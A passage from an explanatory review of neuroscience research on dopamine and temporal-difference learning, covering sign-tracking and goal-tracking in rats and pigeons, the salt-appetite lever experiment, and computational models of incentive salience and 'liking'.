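*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found signs of both kinds of value in one task. Rats foraged for food in a maze where the rewards changed. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose as they ran towards a reward port, in proportion to the value of each location. After a change in reward, some of these values updated progressively along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning. Others updated throughout the maze, including in places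 whose new value the rats would have had to infer from an internal map.

The original TD theory also assumed that dopamine plays no role in learning about features of a reward other than its value, such as flavour. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review experiments with rats and people and conclude that the dopamine signal contains much richer information.

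### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) reject the TD account of dopamine. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to see which events came before it more often than expected by chance. They report that their model, unlike the TD account, matched the dopamine responses in all eight of their tests.

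The chance that juice follows a tone can be very different from the chance that a tone came before the juice. If juice follows the tone half the time and never arrives without it, the first chance is 50% and the second is 100%. The model starts from the second figure, compares it with how common the tone is in general, and uses the result to calculate a forward prediction. On this account, dopamine indicates how strongly an event seems to cause something that matters to the animal.

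*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between the two theories. Mice learned that one odour led to water 75% of the time. The experimenters then gave extra water on trials that had previously been blank. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour preceded it. The first odour still led to water 75% of the time in both groups.

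Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the other group, licking didn't decline and the dopamine response fell much less. The retrospective model predicts a similar fall in both groups, because both got the same amount of water and were given the first odour equally often. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for the model, and none produced the observed pattern.

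The TD error can explain the difference because it subtracts the value of the moment just before the odour. If water may arrive at any time, that moment is more valuable, so the odour improves the mouse's prospects by less. If an odour always announces the water, that moment is less valuable, because the mouse still has to wait for the water after the odour and the delay discounts its value.

This explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A version with no states for this interval predicts no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. The version that worked best assumes that the mouse infers how close the next trial is. With so much freedom to choose states, a theorist could make the TD rule fit many results after the fact. Qian and colleagues partly address this by training small neural networks to predict value from the odours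 and water alone. The networks developed similar internal states and reproduced the main dopamine results, although the researchers concede that the brain couldn't learn by the training method they used.

Garr and colleagues reported in 2024 that the retrospective model explained how dopamine responses change when a cue loses its link to one particular reward. Qian and colleagues found that their TD models could explain those results too. They also acknowledge that looking back from rewards may help an animal work out which states to distinguish. Their experiment is strong evidence against the published retrospective model, but a revised version might do better.

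### Dopamine in place of reward

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) have come closest to observing TD learning in a known circuit. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, they replaced reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in part of the nucleus accumbens. Mice smelled an odour, and stimulation followed on 75% of trials. The experimenters set its strength to match the dopamine response to a drop of water.

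With training, dopamine began to respond to the odour and to dip when the stimulation didn't follow. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, and an earlier study hadn't found them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they stimulated too small an area on one side of the brain, or that natural reward supplies something else that learning needs.

The training also strengthened the response to the odour in a group of accumbens neurons called D1 neurons. These cells responded to the odour but not to the dopamine itself, as a store of value should. The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice in various patterns and recorded the effect on dopamine. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, fell when it stopped, and stayed slightly below normal while it held steady. The TD error behaves the same way. If value holds steady at V and no reward arrives,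 the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1.

The researchers estimated from these responses that γ was about 0.53 per second, so a reward would lose nearly half its value with each second of delay. That is close to one earlier estimate from mice but far from another of about 0.9. In mice trained with real water, shutting down the same part of the accumbens weakened the dopamine response to the odour and strengthened the response to the expected water. Both effects are expected if the region supplies some of the values dopamine neurons use to calculate the error.

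As of 2026, there is good evidence that some dopamine neurons calculate something very close to a TD error, and that their response to a cue can drive learning. The claim that this learning consists only of attaching cached values to cues is much more doubtful. Campbell's mice moved their faces in anticipation after the odour, which suggests that they expected the stimulation, but Sharpe's rats would not work for the cue, which was a harder test.

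## Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

An animal can show that a cue attracts it by walking up to it. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) briefly lit a pecking key, a small disc on the wall, and then gave pigeons food regardless of what the birds had done. The pigeons began to peck the lit key anyway. According to the review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of 70 birds pecked it within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Birds in the comparison groups did not reliably peck unless the light came before the food.

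Brown and Jenkins had wanted to know whether they could skip the usual training, in which an experimenter rewards a bird for movements that come closer and closer to a peck. Their result was surprising because psychologists treated pecking as a model case of behaviour learned from its consequences. But food still followed each peck, so perhaps the birds pecked because pecking seemed to produce the food.

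In 1969 David and Harriet Williams tested this by making each peck turn off the light and cancel the food. Most of their pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and so lost a good deal of food. Other researchers later found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, found that the cancelling rule affected the pigeons' pecking but didn't eliminate it. They gave each bird some trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and others with a white key, where pecking made no difference. A bird that pecked the red key would get less food on red trials, and might peck less for that reason alone, so they matched the frequency of food on white trials to what the bird got on red ones.

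This is hard to explain with a TD learner that stores a value for each action. It would learn a value of 0 for pecking and the value of the food for holding back, so it should stop pecking. The pigeons behaved as if the light attracted them regardless of what pecking it achieved.

### A lever and a food tray

If the cue and the food are in different places, an animal can go to either while it waits. Approaching the cue that predicts reward is called *sign-tracking*, and approaching the place where the reward will arrive is called *goal-tracking*. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used some rats that sign-tracked and others that goal-tracked.

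Many of the rats came from two lines that researchers had bred to be more or less active in an unfamiliar place. In each trial, a lit lever slid into the box for eight seconds. When it withdrew, a banana-flavoured pellet dropped into a tray nearby, and the rats didn't have to do anything to get it. Ten rats from each line had 25 trials a day for 12 days. Rats from the more active line learned to rush to the lever and handle it, while rats from the less active line learned to go to the tray and wait there. Control rats that received levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither habit.

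Flagel and her co-authors argue that the lever predicted food equally well for both lines, because each line's preferred behaviour developed at the same rate. The lines did not differ significantly in how quickly they came to make contact with their targets (P = 0.08) or in how quickly their delay before approaching shortened (P = 0.34). These results do not show that the rats made equal predictions. A P value of 0.08 leaves room for a real difference, and the comparison is between lever touches and tray visits, which may not reflect the strength of a prediction in the same way.

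The next test measured whether the rats would work for the lever itself. After twelve days of training, the rats had 40 minutes in which they could poke their noses into either of two holes. One hole brought the lever out for two seconds and the other did nothing. Neither gave food. The test used ten trained sign-trackers, nine trained goal-trackers, and nine control rats from each line.

Trained rats from both lines poked the working hole more than their controls did, but training made a bigger difference in the sign-trackers (P = 0.04). The controls matter because rats from the sign-tracking line poked more at both holes, including the useless one. The team had found a similar difference in ordinary outbred rats, where the two types poked about equally to begin with. So the lever had become a secondary reinforcer for the goal-trackers too, but it was less effective for them.

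### Dopamine in the two types

The researchers measured dopamine ten times a second over six days of training, using electrodes in the core of the nucleus accumbens of five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever rose and the response to the food fell, much as in Schultz's monkeys, and this difference in how the responses changed over the sessions was significant (F(5,40) = 5.47, P = 0.0006). In the goal-trackers, the changes in the two responses did not differ significantly (F(5,40) = 0.28, P = 0.92), and the response to the food persisted throughout training.

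The researchers also looked at single trials. The sign-trackers' response to the lever grew with the number of trials, which accounted for 14% of its variation, compared with 0.3% among the goal-trackers. These groups are small, but six outbred sign-trackers and five outbred goal-trackers showed the same contrast. It remained when the researchers trained four of each for another four days.

They then tested whether the rats needed dopamine to learn. An hour before each of sessions 1 to 7, they injected the rats with flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Before session 8 they injected only saline, because a rat on the drug might have learned something without being able to show it.

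| | Sign-tracking line | Goal-tracking line |
|---|---|---|
| Rats given flupenthixol in sessions 1–7 | 22 | 16 |
| Rats given salt water throughout | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of the drug during training | Less approach to the lever | Less approach to the tray |
| Drug group in session 8 | Still did not sign-track; differed from the salt-water group (P ≤ 0.01) | Goal-tracked normally; did not differ from the salt-water group (P ≥ 0.6) |

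While the drug was suppressing their behaviour, the goal-trackers had learned that the lever meant food. In session 8, the sign-trackers behaved much like untrained rats and hadn't started going to the tray instead. Flagel and colleagues conclude that rats need dopamine to learn to sign-track but not to learn to goal-track.

The selectively bred rats also differ in other ways. For example, the sign-tracking line is more impulsive and more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine. The recordings from outbred rats make it less likely that breeding explains the whole pattern, but the drug experiment used only the selectively bred rats.

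### Why a single cached value can't explain both types

In the simple TD model, the lever has one value, V, and the dopamine response should move from the food to the lever as V rises. The response moved this way in the sign-trackers. By this measure, V barely changed in the goal-trackers, even though they clearly learned that the lever predicted food.

If the goal-trackers differed only in learning a smaller V, that would explain why they worked less for the lever, but not why they learned to approach the tray about as fast as the sign-trackers learned to approach the lever. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the flupenthixol result. If dopamine carries the only error from which a rat can learn about the lever, blocking it should have kept the goal-trackers from learning.

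The model also has a more basic gap. A high value for "the lever is out" doesn't determine whether the rat should gnaw the lever or stand by the tray. The same pellet comes either way, and a rat at the tray can eat it slightly sooner. Flagel and colleagues interpret the lever's extra pull in sign-trackers as *incentive salience*, a motivational attraction distinct from prediction. Others have tried to explain it by changing what the learner assigns value to.

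### Giving each object its own value

*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reuses a model that the three had built earlier to explain the behavior of Flagel's rats. The model has a model-based part and a model-free part, which jointly choose each action.

The model-based part learns where each action leads and how often reward follows. It then scores each action by its *advantage*, which is the reward expected from that action minus the reward expected from the best one. The best action's advantage is therefore 0, and every worse action's is negative.

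The model-free part stores values for features of a situation, such as the lever, the tray or the food, and not for the situation as a whole. After the animal acts towards a feature f, the error is

error = r + γ × (highest value among the features now present) − V(f)

and the learner corrects V(f) by a fraction of the error, as in the ordinary TD rule. The animal then scores each action by combining the two parts:

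score = (1 − w) × advantage + w × V(feature the action is aimed at)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and differs between animals. The animal is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest score.

The model explains why the lever should attract some rats more than the tray does. The tray stays in the box between trials, when no food comes, and the model lowers its value each time. The lever appears only before food, so it keeps its value. Planning favours the tray, because a rat waiting there can eat at once. A rat with a high w therefore tends to go to the lever, and a rat with a low w to the tray.

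Lesaint and colleagues treat dopamine as the prediction error in the model-free part of their model. If a sign-tracker attends to the lever, the lever's value, V(lever), can rise until the pellet no longer produces an error. A goal-tracker attends to the tray, which loses some value between trials, so the pellet keeps producing an error. If flupenthixol blocks only model-free learning, a goal-tracker can still learn to plan. The model accounts for both the recordings and the drug experiment with one difference between the animals.

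The same idea explains why a pigeon might peck a key even when pecking makes it lose food. Suppose the food is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the light has a feature value of 0.6. Pecking loses the food, so its advantage is −1. Not pecking has an advantage of 0 and, in the model, gets no bonus from the light's value. The scores of the two actions then depend on the weight w.

| w | Score for pecking | Score for holding back |
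|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |

When the light's value is 0.6, pecking scores higher than holding back if w is above 0.625. The model-based part of the score correctly favors holding back, but it is outweighed. Each peck lowers the light's value because no food follows, and the value recovers whenever the bird holds back and gets food. This can keep pecking going at a reduced level, as the Williamses found.

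Their pigeons could also divert their pecks to another lit key, where pecking did not lose them food. This fits the model, in which a second light can have its own attraction. But a light that stays on between trials would be unsuitable, because it should lose value in the same way as the food tray.

Lesaint and colleagues added the rule that holding back earns no bonus later, for the pigeon experiments. They cited evidence that people and animals learn to act more easily than they learn to refrain. They also set the model's parameters by hand and tried to reproduce only the general pattern of results, because they lacked data detailed enough for a closer fit.

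In a more recent pigeon study, Federico Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than the Williamses had. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that Sanabria's sample included more goal-tracking birds. But the procedures also differed. In Sanabria's version, the light stayed on for a fixed time even if the bird pecked, and food came only if the bird hadn't pecked at all. A more convincing test would first sort pigeons into the two types, using a light some distance from the food, and only then make pecking cancel the food.

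### Recalling the food when the cue appears

Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, propose a different change. They keep a TD error but let the animal's prediction rest on two things: the cue itself, and a memory of food that the cue brings to mind, which they call "cue-evoked reward". The total prediction is

V = V(sign) + V(goal)

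where V(sign) is the part learned about the cue and V(goal) is the part learned about the recalled food.

At first the lever doesn't remind the rat of food at all, so the strength of the recall, R, is 0. After each trial with food, R moves some fraction η (eta) of the way towards 1:

R ← R + η × (1 − R)

This step doesn't use the TD error. The recall can then raise V(goal) directly, while the TD error updates both parts of the prediction. The larger V(sign) is relative to V(goal), the more likely the rat is to approach the lever. With Kaveri and Nakahara's settings, a rat approaches the lever about 73% of the time when V(sign) exceeds V(goal) by 0.2, and about 95% of the time when the difference is 0.6.

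The simulated sign-trackers learn quickly from the TD error (a learning rate of 0.2) and slowly from recall (0.01), and the simulated goal-trackers have the reverse rates. After one session of 25 trials, R would be above 0.99 in a goal-tracker but only about 0.22 in a sign-tracker.

To simulate the flupenthixol experiment, Kaveri and Nakahara stopped the model from updating its reward predictions for seven sessions. When they let it update them again in the eighth, goal-tracking appeared quickly and sign-tracking didn't. The simulated goal-trackers had already formed a strong memory of the food and only had to attach a reward prediction to it.

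This isn't independent evidence for the model, because Kaveri and Nakahara knew the result they wanted to explain and assumed that the drug leaves recall learning intact. The same goes for Lesaint's model of the rats. Both models show that a TD error can be part of the explanation, provided the animal also has another way to learn.

Devaluing the food could distinguish the models. In Lesaint's model, a goal-tracker can use the food's new value in its plans at once, while the lever's stored value changes only with further experience. In Kaveri and Nakahara's model, recall records only whether food came, so predicting what a goal-tracker does after devaluation would require an extra term for how much the animal wants that food now.

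### Turning dopamine neurons off and on

Flupenthixol acts throughout the brain for a long time, so it can't show when dopamine matters. In an experiment published in 2025, Ethan Herring, Sara Morrison and their colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh used light to silence or activate dopamine neurons in rats at the moment the food arrived, according to Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*.

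Silencing the neurons suppressed learning to sign-track but not learning to goal-track. Some rats became sign-trackers a few days after the silencing stopped. These results fit the TD account well, because removing the error at the food should keep the lever's value low.

The effect of activating the neurons is harder to explain. The extra stimulation didn't make the rats learn to sign-track any faster, but when it stopped, they made no further progress for a few days. Morrison compares this to giving the rats a bigger reward and then taking half of it away.

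The simple TD rule can explain the pause. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and stimulation makes it worth 2. If the lever's value has reached 1.2 when the stimulation stops, the next pellet produces an error of −0.2, and the value starts to fall. But the same rule makes the lever's value grow faster during stimulation, which should have made the rats sign-track sooner. Morrison suggests that the brain adjusts its learning to the size of the rewards it is used to. If so, the lever's attraction depends on how its value compares with recent rewards.

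*Inhibition of Dopamine Neurons Prevents Incentive Value Encoding of a Reward Cue* describes another experiment, in which dopamine neurons were silenced while the cue was present. About 84% of the rats tended to sign-track under normal conditions. The silencing prevented sign-tracking from developing but did not affect goal-tracking. The same rats developed sign-tracking once the silencing ended.

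Strictly, the TD rule doesn't predict this. A prediction error at the start of the cue should teach the rat about whatever came before the cue, not about the cue itself. Perhaps the rats had learned the cue's value but needed dopamine when it appeared to act on that value. Dopamine released as the cue appears might also reinforce the rat's first steps towards it. If the rats needed dopamine only to act on the value, they should have sign-tracked at full strength as soon as the laser was off.

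The nucleus accumbens seems to matter to goal-trackers as well as sign-trackers. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded from single neurons there and found that increases in firing at the cue reflected how vigorously rats performed either behaviour. Activity related to the reward fell markedly over training only in sign-trackers. The region may therefore help to drive both kinds of approach, and the two types of rat may differ mainly in what they learn when the food arrives.

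### Does a sign-tracker expect the food?

Sign-trackers might rely on cached value, while goal-trackers plan. If so, devaluing the food should immediately weaken goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. Neuroscience News reports that sign-trackers do keep reacting to a cue after its reward is switched to one that doesn't interest them.

Rats that keep reacting to the lever after the food is devalued may react less strongly than before, though this is disputed. Any immediate drop would count against the idea that the lever's pull is entirely cached, because it would suggest that a rat gnawing the lever also has some expectation of the particular food.

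Sign-tracking can change when its consequences change. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation*, rats pressed a lever less over successive sessions once pressing it cancelled their food. But this doesn't show that they expected a particular food, because a model-free learner could also gradually learn to press less when pressing led to no food.

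There is much less evidence that people divide into the same two types. Lesaint and colleagues cite work by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues, who found that many people have trouble learning to withhold an action to get a reward. This resembles the pigeons' difficulty in not pecking, but a bias towards acting isn't necessarily an attraction to a cue. To find human sign-trackers, an experimenter would have to put the cue and the reward in different places, see which one people turned to, and then check whether those drawn to the cue would also work harder to see it.

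## A cue for disgusting salt that becomes wanted at once

The sign-trackers' lever had always come before food that the rats enjoyed, so its past and present values agreed. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) made these values conflict. They trained rats to avoid a lever that came before a disgusting taste, then changed the rats' bodies so that the same taste would be pleasant.

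Twelve rats learned what each of three levers predicted. The first lever slid into the box with its own sound, and soon afterward a tube delivered a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. This solution is about three times as salty as seawater, and rats rarely drink it by choice. A second lever, on the opposite side, came before a sweet sucrose solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

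After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that cause a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been seriously short of sodium before. The next day they saw the levers again, but no solution followed, so they had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

| Lever | Behaviour in training | Behaviour when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Turned away | Approached, sniffed and gnawed it |
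| Sucrose | Approached and nibbled it | No change |
| Control | Mostly ignored it | No change |

The change came on the first presentation of the salt lever. Within a few seconds the rats were grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They gained nothing by this, since the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Rats that had earlier tested as goal-trackers changed as much as the sign-trackers, perhaps because the solution went directly into their mouths and there was no food tray to wait beside.

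In the second half of the session, the salt solution followed the lever again. The rats now licked their lips and paws as they normally would for something sweet. These reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive than it already was.

The rats then had free access to salt for five days. When they next saw the levers without any solution, the salt lever no longer attracted them, and they had partly gone back to avoiding it. They hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day they enjoyed it.

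Earlier experiments had found that rats short of sodium would return to places where they had tasted salt, or drink a flavour that had once come with it. Those rats might have been using the place or flavour to try to get salt. Gnawing a dry metal lever is harder to explain that way. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sucrose lever may have helped make levers attractive to the rats, but it did not make the control lever more attractive.

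### What a stored value predicts

Suppose the salt solution is worth −1 in training and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the TD rule gives the salt lever a value of about −0.99. The injections change what salt is worth to the rat, but not this stored number, so the rat should back away from the lever as it did before.

Seeing the lever without salt would not make it attractive either. Each time, the outcome is less bad than the rat expected, so the lever's value rises by a tenth of its distance from zero. It would be about −0.90 after one presentation and −0.35 after ten, and it would never become positive. If the salt did arrive, now worth +1, the rat would have to taste it seven times before the lever's value rose above zero.

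Wolfe's chimpanzees may have stored one value for their chips when they were hungry and another when they were thirsty. A similar separate value for "the lever when I am short of sodium" would not make a rat gnaw the lever. The rats had never seen the lever while short of sodium, so its value in that state would start at zero or carry over from the old state.

The rats may once have been slightly short of sodium and enjoyed a faint taste of salt in their feed. For this to explain the result, they would have had to generalize from that taste to a solution they knew only as disgusting. That seems unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

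The last test is also hard to explain with a stored value. The rats' most recent tastes of the solution had been pleasant, so the lever's value should have been higher than it was before the injections. Robinson and Berridge describe the return of avoidance as partial, although in the caption to their graph they describe the lever as back near its original level. If the return was partial, the rats may have learned something from the pleasant tastes. Even so, the lever stopped being attractive without any new bad experience.

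### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge has long argued that two brain processes, which people usually experience together, can occur separately. Incentive salience, or "wanting", makes a reward or its cue attractive and hard to ignore. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward when it arrives. The quotation marks distinguish these processes from conscious desires and feelings of enjoyment, which may or may not accompany them.

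Researchers measure "wanting" by what an animal does to get a reward or reach its cue, such as approaching, nibbling or working. They measure "liking" by movements of the face and mouth. Human babies, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Experimenters can put the taste directly into an animal's mouth, so the animal can show "liking" without seeking anything.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount the experiments that led Berridge to abandon the common view that dopamine causes pleasure. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of some rats' brains, including the nucleus accumbens. The rats stopped eating and drinking voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution entered their mouths.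 They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had made them ill.

A rat that has trouble starting to move might also stop eating, so this result alone doesn't prove a loss of "wanting". Stimulating the dopamine system provided further evidence, because it made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their "liking" reactions to it. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce reported wanting but not reported liking, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes.

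Some neuroscientists think that separating "wanting" from "liking" makes motivation needlessly complicated. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, in which genes or learning set certain outcomes as goals. Setting an outcome as a goal both makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when it arrives. The theory is simple and explains why "wanting" and "liking" usually agree. It has more trouble explaining why the rats that lost their dopamine still liked the sweet taste but no longer acted to get it.

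"Wanting" and "liking" rose together in the salt experiment, so it can't separate the two. More than 80% of the rats made "liking" reactions to the salt lever itself before they had tasted any salt in their new state. The experiment does show that what the rats wanted didn't depend only on the value of what they had experienced.

### Adding the state of the body to the equation

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way for a cue's attraction to change at once. They keep the value that the animal has learned but add a factor, κ (kappa), for the present state of its body and brain. When the animal meets the cue, its incentive salience is

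incentive salience = f(r, κ) + γV(s′)

where r is the learned reward associated with the cue and γV(s′) is the same as in the TD rule. The function f takes one of two forms:

multiplying: f(r, κ) = κ × r

adding: f(r, κ) = r + log κ

κ is always positive. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training, and both forms then give the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and being full lowers it below 1.

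Zhang and colleagues' simulation gives the salt lever a learned value of −1.3. If nothing else of value follows, the two forms give these results, using the natural logarithm.

| κ | Multiplying: −1.3 × κ | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −6.50 | 0.31 |

A negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative, so under the first form a strong salt appetite would make the rat avoid the lever more. Under the second form, the lever becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.7.

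A negative κ would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of the rewards too. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 turns the worst into the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the least unpleasant solution becomes the most pleasant. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what usually happens when an appetite changes.

The stored value stays the same throughout. Once the rat has enough sodium again, κ returns to 1 and the lever becomes repulsive without any relearning, much as it did in the experiment.

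The model describes the change better than it explains it. Nobody measured κ separately, and the theorist chooses between multiplying and adding according to whether the value has to change sign. Zhang and colleagues also say that each appetite has its own κ, which affects only the relevant rewards and their cues. This is why the salt lever changed and the sucrose lever didn't. But to apply the right κ, the rat's brain must have recorded that the lever leads to salt, because a stored value of −1.3 could equally have come from an electric shock.

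Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, support a sudden change. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats learned that one tone came before very salty water and another before sucrose. At first only the sucrose tone made the neurons fire strongly. When the rats became short of sodium for the first time, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sucrose tone, before the rats had tasted salt again. Rats can't approach or gnaw a tone, so those movements can't account for the firing. But neurons can't fire at a rate below zero, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the firing alone would fit the multiplying form too.

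The multiplying form was tested on rats that had learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sucrose. If the sucrose is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 2 raises the second cue's incentive salience from 1 to 2 and leaves the first cue's at 0.9. As predicted, amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, selectively strengthened the neurons' response to the second cue. But the rats got sucrose during these tests and could have learned from it, so the salt result is better evidence for an instant change.

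Robinson and Berridge also looked for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in a separate group of 21 rats. In the ventral tegmental area, Fos was more than 450% higher in rats that were short of sodium and saw the salt lever than in rats in a normal state. Sodium shortage alone had no significant effect there. The groups were small, and Fos can't show when the neurons fired or how much dopamine they released.

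### Desire, planning or an inborn rule

Berridge takes the salt result as evidence that desire is a separate process from prediction. Berridge (2023) argues that the two usually match so well that some theorists define desire as the prediction of gain, but that incentive salience can make an animal want even an outcome it remembers and expects to be bad. Terry Robinson and Berridge apply the same idea to addiction, in which people may crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

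The salt experiment supports only part of this claim. The rats certainly had bad memories of the solution, but they may not have expected it to be bad, because most of them licked their lips at the lever. If the lever made them anticipate a pleasant taste, their desire matched their prediction and conflicted only with their memory.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain the result as a kind of model-based evaluation. They propose that a cue can bring a particular outcome to mind, which the brain then evaluates according to the body's present state. In this account, the lever reminds the rat of salt, which the rat now finds good. Researchers usually apply model-based evaluation only to choosing actions, and treat responses to cues as model-free.

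Dayan and Berridge acknowledge a gap in this explanation. A planner normally looks up how good an outcome was in the past, but the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt. They picture possible futures as a branching tree, which had no leaf for pleasant salt, so one "would be required somehow to bud". Their account specifies what the rat must remember, but doesn't explain how the brain gives that memory a value it has never had.

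There is some evidence for similar changes in people. *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* reports experiments in which volunteers' startle responses and sweating increased as soon as they learned that a strong unpleasant stimulus would return, before they had felt it again. A model-free learner's responses would have increased only after it felt the stimulus again. But in two of the experiments the volunteers also reacted more to a cue that had always been safe, so some of the increase may have been general alarm.

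The missing value for salt could be inborn. A rat might learn only that the lever means salt is about to arrive. Older circuits in its hypothalamus and brainstem could then apply a fixed rule: if the body is short of sodium and salt is on the way, treat this as good. Wild animals run short of sodium, and the shortage can kill them, so natural selection would plausibly have favored such a rule. The rat would not need to plan or to have ever found salt pleasant.

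An inborn rule doesn't immediately adjust an animal's wants to every change in its bodily state. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to get sugar water with one action and food pellets with another, then tested them when thirsty, with neither reward available. The rats preferred the action that had brought sugar water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. They seemed to have to learn from that experience that sugar water was especially good for thirst.

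The difference may be due to how soon the reward arrives. The salt went into the rat's mouth as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to perform an action, walk to where the drink arrived, and open a flap. If the brain's expectation of a particular taste fades over a few seconds or steps, it would be too weak at the time of the action to trigger an inborn response. The action's stored value extends further back in time, but it changes only with experience.

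Balleine found that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to look for the food. The change in appetite seemed to affect flap opening at once, but lever pressing only after more experience.

Another salt experiment, from 1983, fits this explanation. Some rats pressed a lever for salty water and got plain water without pressing, while others pressed for plain water and got salty water without pressing. When the rats first became short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt in training. The rats may have become more active because the box made them expect salt, without connecting the salt to the lever. The timing explanation is still tentative, because the experiments also differed in the reward and in the kind of need.

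A learner can keep the TD rule if it stores more than one number. *Reward Bases* describes a model that learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights each prediction by the animal's present needs. For example, the salt lever might predict one unit of salt. If salt's weight is −1 when the rat has plenty of sodium, the lever's value is also −1. When a shortage changes the weight to +1, the lever's value immediately becomes +1. The rat can learn to predict salt through ordinary TD errors, but the weight has to come from another source.

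The salt experiment doesn't distinguish Pavlovian planning from an inborn rule, because either could make the lever attractive at once. Researchers could test between them by lengthening the delay between the lever and the salt, which should weaken an inborn response more than a plan, or by using a need that rats had no chance to evolve a response to. On either explanation, the rats had learned which outcome the lever predicted, and a single cached value doesn't contain that information.

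### "Liking" as an early estimate of value

If "wanting" moves an animal to act, it isn't obvious why the animal also needs "liking". Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that pleasure helps with the credit-assignment problem. Food benefits an animal only after digestion, by which time the animal may have done many other things. The taste provides an early guess at how good the food will be.

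Dayan borrows a method from reinforcement learning called potential-based shaping. It gives each state a hint, φ (phi), about the reward to come, and adds the change in that hint to the TD error. Without discounting, the error becomes

TD error = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that "wanting" has to repay. Tasting something sweet raises φ, which produces an immediate positive error. When digestion is over, φ falls back to zero and cancels the earlier gain. The reward from digestion makes up for this fall if the food was as nutritious as it tasted, but an artificial sweetener leaves the animal with a negative error.

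He simulated three foods: one sweet but without nutrients, one nutritious but not sweet, and one moderate in both. A simplified version has two steps, from choosing to tasting and from tasting to digestion. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of choosing each food changes as follows.

| Food | Hint from taste (φ) | Reward from digestion (r) | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
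| Sweet, no nutrients | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nutritious, not sweet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Moderate in both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |

The sweet food is the most attractive at first, but its value eventually falls to zero. The nutritious food's value rises slowly at first but ends up the highest. The hint speeds up learning when it is accurate, but doesn't change the total reward the learner predicts in the long run.

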